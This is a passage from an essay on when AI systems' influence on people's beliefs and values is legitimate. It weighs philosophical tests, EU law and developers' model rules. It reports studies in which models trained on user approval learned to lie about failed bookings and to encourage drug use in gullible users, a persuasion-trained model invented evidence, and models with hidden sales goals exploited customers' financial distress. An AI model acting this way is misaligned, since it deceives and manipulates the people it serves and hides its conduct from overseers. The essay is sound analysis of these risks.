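Records of ordinary use have the opposite weakness. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude users regretted having acted against their own values, but nobody had assigned those users to Claude at random, and some might have done the same after talking to a friend. Comparing heavy users with light ones has a similar problem. If the heavy users of a companion app were lonelier, the app might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have been more drawn to it, and both could be true of the same person.

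A more direct experiment would let people set their own limits. Researchers could randomly assign users to a flattering companion or a plain one and ask how many minutes a day they want to spend on it. If people exceeded their limit by an average of 5 minutes with the plain version and 40 with the flattering one, the flattery probably caused the extra 35 minutes. Some users might have come to want longer conversations, so the researchers should ask every week whether the old limit still stands. This would separate users who have changed their minds and raised their limit from those with the bookkeeper's problem, who keep the limit but break it every night.

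### Commitments that close off choices

If the test treated every irreversible change as illegitimate, it would rule out much of what people value most. Every serious commitment makes some later choices harder. As Baylis points out, marriage ends life as a bachelor. A parent can't undo having a child, and someone who has learned to read can't look at a street sign and see only shapes.

The test can allow for this by separating the number of options someone has from her ability to choose among them. Some casinos let gamblers ban themselves from entering. A gambler who does this has fewer options but more control over her life. The parent has lost options too, but she can still decide how to bring up the child, notice when she is doing it badly, and try something else.

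Requiring that people be able to stop at every moment would also be too strict. A commenter on Ammann's account compares some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A patient who has swallowed psilocybin can't stop the experience for the next few hours. It matters more that she can think critically about it the following week and drop any conclusions that no longer convince her.

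### Bad values in a working mind

A more serious objection is that someone can acquire terrible values while keeping all of his abilities. In a thought experiment familiar to LessWrong readers, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more like a murderer. He accepts because of the good he could do with the money. He then minds the next pill slightly less, and the one after that less still. He remains able to refuse at every stage, but gradually stops wanting to.

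A chatbot could do something similar with words. Suppose it tells a man a true story each day about a crime committed by an immigrant, and never mentions the far larger number of immigrants who committed none. After a year he despises immigrants. He can still read other newspapers, talk to his neighbours and change his mind, and he would do so if he saw a reason to. The chatbot therefore passes this test, although it has misled him badly.

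Someone could reply that the man can no longer correct himself, because he has lost the sympathy that would have prompted him to do it. But then the man who gave up meat fails the test too, because he has lost the untroubled attitude to eating animals that might have led him back to it. If losing the wish to turn back counts as an impairment, honest persuasion impairs people whenever it succeeds completely. If it doesn't, Gandhi's pills pass the test. Ammann accepts that self-determination is only part of what makes a change legitimate and offers it as a starting point. That seems right, because the test can show that someone is trapped but not that they have been misled.

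### Which of the three users could turn back

The man who gave up meat passes this test easily, because he can still read a defence of farming, go back to the assistant with new objections, or start eating meat again.

The coach does better on this test than on those based on size or route. The drinker had tried for years to correct himself and failed each time because of the craving, so removing it gives him back some control. The exercises bypass his reasoning, but they help him act on a decision he reached by reasoning. He may never again be able to enjoy a drink. This is a real loss, but it is limited to one pleasure, whereas his drinking affected his work, money and evenings. A coach that could weaken the craving without making alcohol disgusting would be better.

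The companion's user is the hardest to judge. She can interrupt the influence by switching off the app, but she may not know that the company tuned the flattery to keep her paying, in which case she can't assess it properly. Her ability to change back also depends on other people. Baylis holds that people work out who they are partly through how others respond to them, and friends who have stopped calling may no longer treat her as a friend. If she has tried to spend fewer evenings with the chatbot and failed, or if it pleads with her whenever she says goodnight, the test counts against the chatbot. But she may never have tried, because she is happy as she is. If she were still able to leave, the chatbot would pass the test even if the company had designed it so that she would never want to.

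## Judging by whose purpose the change serves

The company tuned the companion's flattery to keep its user paying. That purpose is central to another test, under which changing someone's mind is illegitimate if the influencer does it for their own ends or a third party's, and not for those of the person being influenced.

Two men could take the same drug to lower their sex drive. One has urges that frighten him, and he asks his doctor for help. The other is in prison for a sexual offence, and the parole board will release him only if he takes the drug. The drug may have the same effect on both men's desires, but the first takes it for his own sake, while the board wants the second to take it for the sake of other people.

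### Libido-lowering drugs and the courts

Most of these drugs lower testosterone or block its effects, and a man's sexual desire usually returns after he stops taking them. The physical effects are often severe (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025, *The Right to Personal Integrity*), and with long use they can include thinning bones. The number of crimes the drugs prevent is harder to measure, because men who agree to take them may already be more determined not to reoffend. A man who attacks people out of anger may also continue even if he feels less desire. Some jurisdictions hold that preventing harm justifies the drugs' effects, but this remains controversial.

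The parole board fails a strict purpose test because it acts for the public, even though protecting the public is its best reason for acting. As Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen point out in *The Negative Dimension* (2025), criminal justice systems routinely try to change offenders' minds through compulsory programmes, therapy and psychiatric drugs. Prison changes people too, sometimes by traumatising them. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that it is hard to accept prison and still reject compulsory neurointerventions just because they alter someone's personality. Thomas Douglas, who defends a right against mental interference, has also suggested that committing a crime may make a person liable to some medical treatment without consent. But prison's effects on people's minds may instead be a reason to use prison less.

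Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno propose a right to psychological continuity, which would protect people from having others alter their habitual thoughts, preferences and choices without consent. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that the milder techniques would threaten continuity in Parfit's demanding sense. For example, researchers trying to reduce aggression pass a weak current through the scalp for about twenty minutes, and the most common side effects are itching and tingling. Narrative identity seems more at risk. A man who has thought of himself as a hothead since his teens might struggle to understand a sudden calm he never agreed to.

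But Ligthart and colleagues also imagine a prisoner who has tried for years to control his temper. Brain stimulation frightens him, and he agrees to it only because it could help him get parole. It works, and he is delighted. They think the change may fit his life story even if the pressure made his consent invalid. The state wanted him calmer for the public's sake, while he wanted to be calmer for his own, so a test that relies on identifying a single purpose has no clear answer.

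Human rights law can permit an interference with a person even when it serves other people's purposes. The European Court of Human Rights counts even a cheek swab taken without consent as an interference with bodily integrity, though Ligthart and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether secretly making someone happier with antidepressants would infringe mental integrity. A state can justify many such interferences if they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and are proportionate to that aim. A purpose test could make the same exception, but anyone applying it would then have to judge how good the purpose is as well as whose it is.

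Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe a version that handles mixed motives better. On this version, influence may be wrong if it advances someone else's interests over those of the person influenced, whether or not the influencer gains or the person ends up worse off. A dentist who recommends a £600 crown profits from her advice, but that alone doesn't show the advice is wrong. If she would also recommend the crown when a £90 filling would do just as well, she is putting her income ahead of the patient's interests. The cases to examine are therefore those where the two people's interests conflict.

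### Purposes in a system that may not have any

Unlike a dentist, who has intentions even if she conceals them, a chatbot may have no settled intentions, and it could manipulate people without anyone at the company wanting it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses that possibility in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Engineers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. For an AI companion trained to maximise subscriptions, one arrow would run from its messages to the user's attachment and another from that attachment to subscription payments. The system's actions therefore affect its reward through the user's state of mind, which gives it an incentive to change that state of mind. It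 might still never learn to do so, and a model trained to imitate text from the internet can pick up manipulative habits that nobody rewarded.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" without claiming that the system has a mind. A system intends an influence if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, engineers could retrain the companion with simulated users who stay longer when it criticises them. If it switched from flattery to criticism, that would suggest it had flattered people to make them stay rather than out of habitual politeness.

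Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask her whether the system tried to change her, but the question may suggest the answer, and she may misunderstand how the system works. They could instead measure how well users predict what the system will do, since a person who understands a system is harder to influence covertly.

Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system harms a person if the person would have been better off, on balance, had it not acted. This definition needs a baseline, which raises the same difficulties as in the size test. It is also doubtful that harm should be required. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Many would call this default beneficial, but it may still bypass people's deliberation.

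Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four into one definition. Incentives are probably the most useful for a purpose test, because a company can inspect its training set-up without having to decide whether its product intends anything.

### Serving the user before or after the change

A company might hope to pass the test by building a system whose only goal is to satisfy its user. But if the system can change what she wants, someone has to decide whether it should satisfy her earlier or her later wants. The example of Bob and his conspiracy theories showed this difficulty in Carroll and colleagues' model. A two-step example makes the possible answers easier to compare.

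Suppose a system can either leave Nina alone for two weeks, which scores 0 by any values she might have, or spend both weeks getting her into a new activity. Each week of the activity scores −2 by her present values. Her values change after the first week, and each week of the activity scores +5 by her new values.

| Objective | Score for the activity | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Score each week by the values she has at the time | −2 + 5 = +3 | Changes her |
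| Score both weeks by her later values | 5 + 5 = +10 | Changes her |
| Score both weeks by her earlier values | −2 − 2 = −4 | Leaves her alone |
| Act only if neither set of values prefers inaction | −4 (earlier), +10 (later) | Leaves her alone |

If the activity is playing online slot machines, the first two objectives reward the system for getting Nina hooked. If it is swimming, and Nina starts out afraid of water but is later glad to have lost that fear, the last two block a welcome change. The numbers are the same in both cases, so none of these objectives can give the right result in both. Using the values she would have had without the system doesn't help if she would have stayed afraid, because swimming would still score −4.

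Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases with two sets of values and no way back. They prove that a system using the first objective will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and life after the change scores higher on average than the best it could achieve without it. A system that plans only one step ahead may never get past the initial penalty of −2. But short-sighted systems will serve clickbait to win a click now, even if it later loses the user's trust.

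A system that maximises someone's earlier values can also push him into a life he comes to dislike. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he dislikes it, because that is what the earlier Derek would have wanted.

Each of these systems tries to satisfy the person by some version of that person's own values, so none has an ulterior purpose. "For the person's ends" is therefore an incomplete instruction. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the same problem in people whose moral preferences shift over time. It argues that developers should follow some of these shifts and perhaps ignore others, which requires knowing what caused them. The purpose test can't assume that knowledge, because it was supposed to help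 sort good causes from bad ones.

### What models learned from approval

In practice, developers don't have access to anyone's values, so they train on signs of approval instead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can teach a model to deceive and manipulate users. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

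In a setting that resembled therapy, 2% of the users were gullible and gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else ordinary advice. It did not differ from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, so asking a system about its purpose is a poor way to apply this test.

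The researchers had chosen settings in which they expected trouble, and no real person gave feedback. Later evidence from real users shows a milder effect in the same direction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!" after being trained partly on people's "Love" reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained with the most weight on those reactions.

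A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. Users tend to like flattery, so training a system on their approval can teach it to flatter them even if nobody at the company wants that.

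Rewarding a system for changing minds has produced worse behaviour than rewarding it for being liked. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. One model played a prosecutor and another a juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much more likely the juror became to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, but when facing a stubborn juror it invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps.

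Logical arguments also tended to go with large shifts in the juror's belief, so the model could earn the reward without dishonesty but had no reason to prefer honest methods. Some of its false claims may not have been lies, since the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims during training. Teaching them to recognise such claims worked almost perfectly but hardly reduced their use of dishonest and coercive methods. Penalising those methods cut their use by more than half, though the prosecutor then ended up only about a quarter more persuasive than it started.

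Competition creates similar pressure. In simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Training them to attract attention on social media raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception and disinformation rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### A purpose the customer cannot see

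Someone can also give a chatbot a purpose directly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to a controlled experiment on the purpose test in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They asked 15 language models to advise customers choosing between two options and recorded each model's recommendation. Then they told the model, in instructions hidden from the customer, to sell the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the airline's instruction, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as a reason.

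Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The exceptions suggest that developers can prevent this. GPT-6.1-sol pursued the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, and another model advised a customer with little money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

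The experiment used invented customers, so it can't show how many real people would have taken the voucher. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sabour and colleagues in which people talked to advisers with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful.

An outsider who reads only the conversation can often see that a reply exploits someone's troubles, but not who intended it. When models were instructed to hide the company's goal and sound neutral, software trained on open sales pitches did little better than chance at telling whether a push came from the company or from the model's own habits. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the software on disguised examples helped considerably, though it still did worse on kinds of disguise it had not seen.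 Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their commercial goals, which would be more reliable than guessing.

### Good purposes and no purpose

Influence can be wrong even when its purpose is known and kind. The barista who slipped an antidepressant into her customer's coffee wanted only to cheer him up. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report the view that such paternalism fails to respect people as rational agents, even when it makes them better off. They also describe a harder case, in which a physiotherapy robot hides a stroke patient's true progress because that may help her recover. If the deception works, she may be grateful. But she may also have wanted to know the truth, and the robot's good purpose doesn't give it the right to decide for her whether she should.

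It is also not always wrong to change someone for other people's benefit. A campaigner who persuades a banker to give a tenth of his salary to malaria prevention is trying to help children, not the banker. The banker ends up poorer, but he has no grounds for complaint if the campaigner was honest.

Side effects pose the opposite problem, because they serve nobody's purpose. The doctors whose patient became manic were trying to help him move, and the elderly man's hypersexuality was no use to anyone. Most unwelcome changes that follow deep brain stimulation are like this, so none of those would count as illegitimate under a test based on purpose. That may be the right judgment of the doctors, at least until they find out what is happening, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to turn down the current.

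The philosopher Marcia Baron's account of manipulation suggests a way to partly fix this test. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, someone can manipulate without intending to if she has some aim and is reckless about how she achieves it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. If it had kept the update because users came back more often, it could hardly have called the flattery a side effect. With this addition, the test covers harm that someone knows about and tolerates, but still not harm that nobody has noticed.

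### Who gains from the three conversations

The meat case passes this test because the assistant was answering questions the man wanted to discuss. But if a company selling plant-based burgers ran the assistant and had secretly told it to persuade people to give up meat, the change would fail, even if every argument were identical. The man might reasonably feel that the company should have told him, and he might check the arguments again. If they hold up, it is hard to see why he should go back to eating meat.

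The companion fails this test more clearly than it fails any of the others. The company tuned its flattery to keep the user paying, so it doesn't matter that she is content, that she chose the app or that she could leave. She would have a stronger complaint if it flattered her most on the days when she was thinking of cancelling. However, a charity could build the same chatbot to comfort lonely people, and it would pass the test even if it sent her exactly the same messages and she lost touch with the same friends.

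The coach passes this test because the drinker chose the goal. The company's profit doesn't change that as long as its interests match his, but sometimes they may not. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become dangerously ill, so the coach may need to send him to a doctor, even though the company might lose a subscriber. If the coach kept him doing exercises on the app instead, it would fail the test. If a court had ordered him to use the coach after he was caught driving drunk, he would be in much the same position as the man before the parole board, because the same exercises would now be for the sake of other people on the road.

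## What laws and AI developers' rules forbid today

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is the closest thing the EU has to a ban on altering minds. Point (a) prohibits an AI practice that meets all four of its conditions.

1. A company or public body puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
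3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission explained these conditions in guidelines published in February 2025. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under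 Article 5. The Commission's examples are therefore the best available evidence of what the ban means, though a court could disagree with them.

### Techniques that users cannot notice or resist

Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice and messages hidden under other sounds. The Commission also includes influence that people don't know is happening, don't understand, or don't realise is affecting their values and opinions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended a similar definition. Taken literally, the Commission's wording is broad enough to cover a good AI tutor that orders its examples so that the answer seems obvious, since few students would notice how it did so. The tutor is legal only because it doesn't meet the ban's other conditions.

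A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aims to. Such techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and they can count as manipulative even when people notice them but can't resist. A loot box run by an AI might qualify, since a player can know how the rewards work and still keep buying.

No human needs to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". This closes a gap in the purpose test, because a company can't defend itself by showing that it meant well. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because doing so earns good feedback in training. Williams and colleagues trained a small model to win a thumbs up, and it learned to encourage drug use in gullible users. That model fits the Commission's description well. Incidental manipulation doesn't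 count, as long as the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. True information might also count as misleading. The Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The chatbot that told a man one true story a day about a crime committed by an immigrant passed the test of whether he could still change course, but it would be more likely to violate this part of Article 5.

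Lawful persuasion is outside the ban. According to the Commission, a system that persuades is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation usually works covertly and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. The Commission considers how the influence works, whether it is truthful, whether the person consents and what the influencer's purpose is. It doesn't rank these factors, so an honest sales pitch with a selfish purpose and a well-meant deception are both hard to classify.

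### Bad decisions and serious harm

Applying the third condition means working out what the person would otherwise have decided. The Commission would normally consider an average member of the group that the system targets. When a system tailors its messages, an authority may instead consider the effect on a particular individual, and with chatbots this will often be necessary. The authority doesn't have to prove that the technique has already changed anyone's decision, only that it is likely or able to do so.

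The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people should understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Hardly anyone who downloads a companion app knows how it might affect their behaviour. But Article 5 prohibits the app's techniques only if they are also likely to cause significant harm.

That harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed, but the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be significant. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden instruction recommended a $150 voucher to an airline customer who could have had a $420 refund. A customer who followed the advice would lose $270. If 100,000 customers did so, the airline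 would gain $27 million, but an authority might still decide that none of them had suffered significant harm. EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it would probably be more effective against the airline.

The harm condition also exempts covert influence that benefits people. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. In this example, it doesn't say whether the smokers agreed.

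Consent matters elsewhere in the guidelines. An app may use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it is open about them and its users freely agree. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, protects lawful medical treatment and gives explicit consent as an example of the standards such treatment should meet. But an influence that is unlikely to cause significant harm falls outside Article 5 with or without consent. A rule like this would not cover the barista who slipped a mild antidepressant into her customer's coffee, though other laws would.

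Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. One app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms as serious as suicide. The other has a human-like design that makes it more engaging, but it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The ban doesn't cover the second app. The companion's user falls somewhere between these examples. She is attached to the chatbot and has lost touch with her friends, but she is content. Her case would depend on whether an authority regarded the loss of her friends as serious psychological harm, and whether it could show that the flattery had caused it. The Commission recognises that such harm can build up slowly and be hard to see at first.

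Point (b) of Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It applies even if the system doesn't impair their ability to make informed decisions, because they may already be less able to protect themselves. The Commission gives the example of a system that imitates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under point (b), since anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still violate point (a). A lonely 15-year-old therefore has much better protection from an AI companion than a lonely 40-year-old woman does.

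### Values that change before behaviour does

Franklin and colleagues objected that a draft of the Act protected behaviour but not preferences. Changing what someone wants may have no visible effect until much later. Suppose a health chatbot spends a year teaching a man to despise doctors. He is well, so he does nothing differently. Two years later he finds a lump and refuses to have it examined. An authority that looked only for distorted behaviour during the year of conversations would have found none.

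They proposed that the Act expressly forbid systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. Legislators did not adopt this, and the final text still refers to behaviour. But the Commission's guidelines have narrowed the gap by treating interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of an impaired decision, and by allowing for harm that appears later if it is reasonably likely. The Act might well cover the man's case if the company could have foreseen that its chatbot would put people off medical care.

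Slow changes in values can still fall outside Article 5 if they don't lead to a decision that a regulator would call significantly harmful. For example, a chatbot might make a woman less curious, or less fond of her sister. She might visit her sister as often as before but enjoy it less.

Adding the word "preferences" would give the law a better target, but it would not be enough to fix this. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. A music app that gets its users to enjoy jazz has changed their preferences in this sense, and so has the assistant in the meat case. Franklin and colleagues would forbid only changes that distort preferences, but regulators would still have no test for which changes are distortions.

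The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended Article 5. It left the manipulation ban unchanged but added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Both prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Under the ban on intimate images, consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, a condition the manipulation ban lacks. But the ban on intimate images protects people from what others do with their likeness, not from changes to what they think or want.

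### Rights to an intact mind

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights offers more general protection, giving everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. In medicine and biology, it requires free and informed consent. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so the companion's user couldn't simply sue the company under it. It matters more as a reason for making and interpreting other laws. The EU cites Article 3 to defend the new bans on sexual images, while the Commission traces the manipulation ban mainly to the Charter's right to human dignity.

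Philosophers disagree about what mental integrity means, which leaves courts with little guidance. *Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) explains why a right to bodily integrity may not be enough to protect the mind. Someone could stimulate another person's brain through the scalp without consent, seriously interfering with that person's mind while hardly affecting the body. But like Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel, Ligthart and colleagues warn that a right to mental integrity could become very broad, and they think it would have to exclude honest persuasion by argument. A court that followed them would need a test of how someone's mind was changed before it could apply the right to a chatbot.

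Chile has gone further by amending its constitution. The 2021 amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and calls for a law that especially protects brain activity and the information drawn from it. The Supreme Court first applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a headset made by Emotiv that records electrical activity in the brain. He complained about how the company kept and used his data, and the court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The ruling protects people from having their brains read without proper consent, but it gives little guidance on changing people's minds, and Girardi didn't complain that the headset had altered his.

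UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a legally non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It emphasises explicit consent and mental privacy, advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes, and raises concerns about products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Those concerns fit the companion well, but the recommendation is about neurotechnology, a term Ligthart and colleagues use for devices that measure the brain's structure or activity or intervene in that activity. An ordinary chatbot does neither, even if it changes its user more than Girardi's headset changed him.

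### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for how their own models may influence people. These rules can cover conversations that the law doesn't, because a company doesn't have to prove harm before correcting its model. But companies can change the rules at any time, so the date of each version matters.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, as published in January 2026, whether influence is legitimate depends largely on the method used. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. It may appeal to their emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution lists as a warning sign of manipulation that Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if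 they found out.

This resembles Christman's condition that a person would not feel alienated from her values if she learned how she got them. Both work less well on someone who knows she is being flattered and enjoys it.

The constitution applies a version of the approval test to dependence. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude doesn't have to teach her. The companion's user might also endorse her dependence. Anthropic adds that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support.

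OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives more weight to purpose. The versions from late 2025 forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising some views. This rule alone wouldn't cover the airline's hidden instruction, since the agenda was the airline's. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost always declined to pursue such goals in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, so its training evidently covered more than this rule.

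A passage OpenAI added in October 2025 is more useful in the companion case. Under it, the assistant should support users' ties to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The rule applies without proof that the user made a bad decision or suffered serious harm. Of all these rules, it comes closest to addressing her friends' complaint. But it covers only OpenAI's models, and a company that sells companionship has less reason to adopt it.

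Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, instead describes levels of capability at which a model may need additional safeguards. One level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company could use this level to identify a model capable of swinging an election, but it isn't meant for detecting harm to one person, such as a woman who has stopped calling her friends.

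### The three conversations under these rules

The persuasion in the meat case is lawful under Article 5 and fits Anthropic's list of acceptable methods. If a company that sells plant-based burgers had secretly given the assistant its goal, the persuasion would have a hidden aim. Article 5's ban would probably still not apply, because giving up meat is hardly a significant harm.

The coach is also lawful if it explains its exercises and the drinker agrees to them. Judging by the Commission's example of the chatbot for smokers, it may be lawful even if it doesn't explain them. But if it pushed a heavy drinker to stop suddenly and he became dangerously ill, the company could be breaking the law. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that urges people to exercise without rest or water. It considers this chatbot prohibited even if the company never intended the harm, because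 the company failed to take precautions. Franklin and colleagues raised a related concern about an exemption for therapy in the draft Act, since the European Medicines Agency did not regulate digital treatments.

The companion most clearly breaks OpenAI's rule on isolation. It probably also breaks Anthropic's rules on flattery and reliance, but it may well be legal. The table lists the tests that matter most in each text. A dash means the text makes little or no use of that test.

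| Text | Size of change | Route | Consent | Authenticity | Approval | Ability to change course | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), with guidelines | Material distortion and significant harm | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Relevant in some cases | – | – | Lasting harm counts for more | Harmful aim sufficient but not necessary |
| EU Charter, Article 3 | – | – | Required in medicine and biology | – | – | – | – |
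| Chile's constitution and 2023 ruling | – | – | Needed for use of brain data | – | – | – | – |
| UNESCO recommendation | – | – | Explicit consent | – | – | Concern about addiction | – |
| Anthropic's constitution | – | No exploiting of weaknesses or biases | – | – | Reliance endorsed on reflection | Support for independent thinking | No engagement against the user's interests |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | – | No manipulation or hiding of facts | – | – | – | Support for ties to other people | No agenda of the assistant's own |
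| Google DeepMind's framework | Substantial change with severe harm | – | – | – | – | – | Concern about misuse |

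## Applying the tests inside a conversation

OpenAI's rule against encouraging isolation helps the companion's user only if the chatbot can tell that she is becoming isolated. A psychiatrist who suspects that stimulation has changed a patient can check what the patient was like before surgery, talk to his wife and see him again in a month. A chatbot has only what the user types and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations. If she writes that her friends have become unbearable, it can't ask them for their side, and it won't learn whether she made up with them unless she mentions it.

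A model given only one side of a dispute is likely to favor that side. Anthropic looked for requests for personal guidance in conversations that about 639,000 people had with its model Claude in March and April 2026. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* quotes the company as reporting that Claude commonly agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, though it had only the user's account.

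Given these limits, the tests of the AI's own conduct work best. A chatbot can check whether a claim is true before making it, whether its message gives the user a reason, whether she asked for this kind of help, and whether its instructions put someone else's interests ahead of hers. It can't inspect how the company trained it, so the purpose test also depends on the developer.

Other tests depend on facts about the user. The size test requires a record of her earlier views. Judging her true self requires knowing much of her life story, and the judgment will probably reflect the judge's values anyway. A chatbot can ask whether she approves of how she has changed, but its flattery may have produced her answer. Trouble changing course is sometimes easier to notice, because she may write that she meant to log off an hour ago.

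A developer can supply some of what is missing. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot over time and found that the way they used it hardly changed. The study did not measure users' values, but a company could track those across sessions too. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with a chatbot for weeks, then spent a two-hour interview examining the AI's portrait of their values. A portrait from the first few weeks could serve as a record of the person's earlier values. More simply, a developer could ask new users what they would least like to lose, as researchers asked patients before brain surgery. Either record would also be very useful to a manipulator, so the user should control who sees it.

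A contact chosen by the user can partly substitute for relatives. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or family member whom the company may alert. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the alert mentions a concern about self-harm and doesn't include the conversation. The feature wouldn't help the companion's user, who is content, but she could choose a friend to receive a similar alert if she withdrew from people.

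### What 1.5 million conversations show

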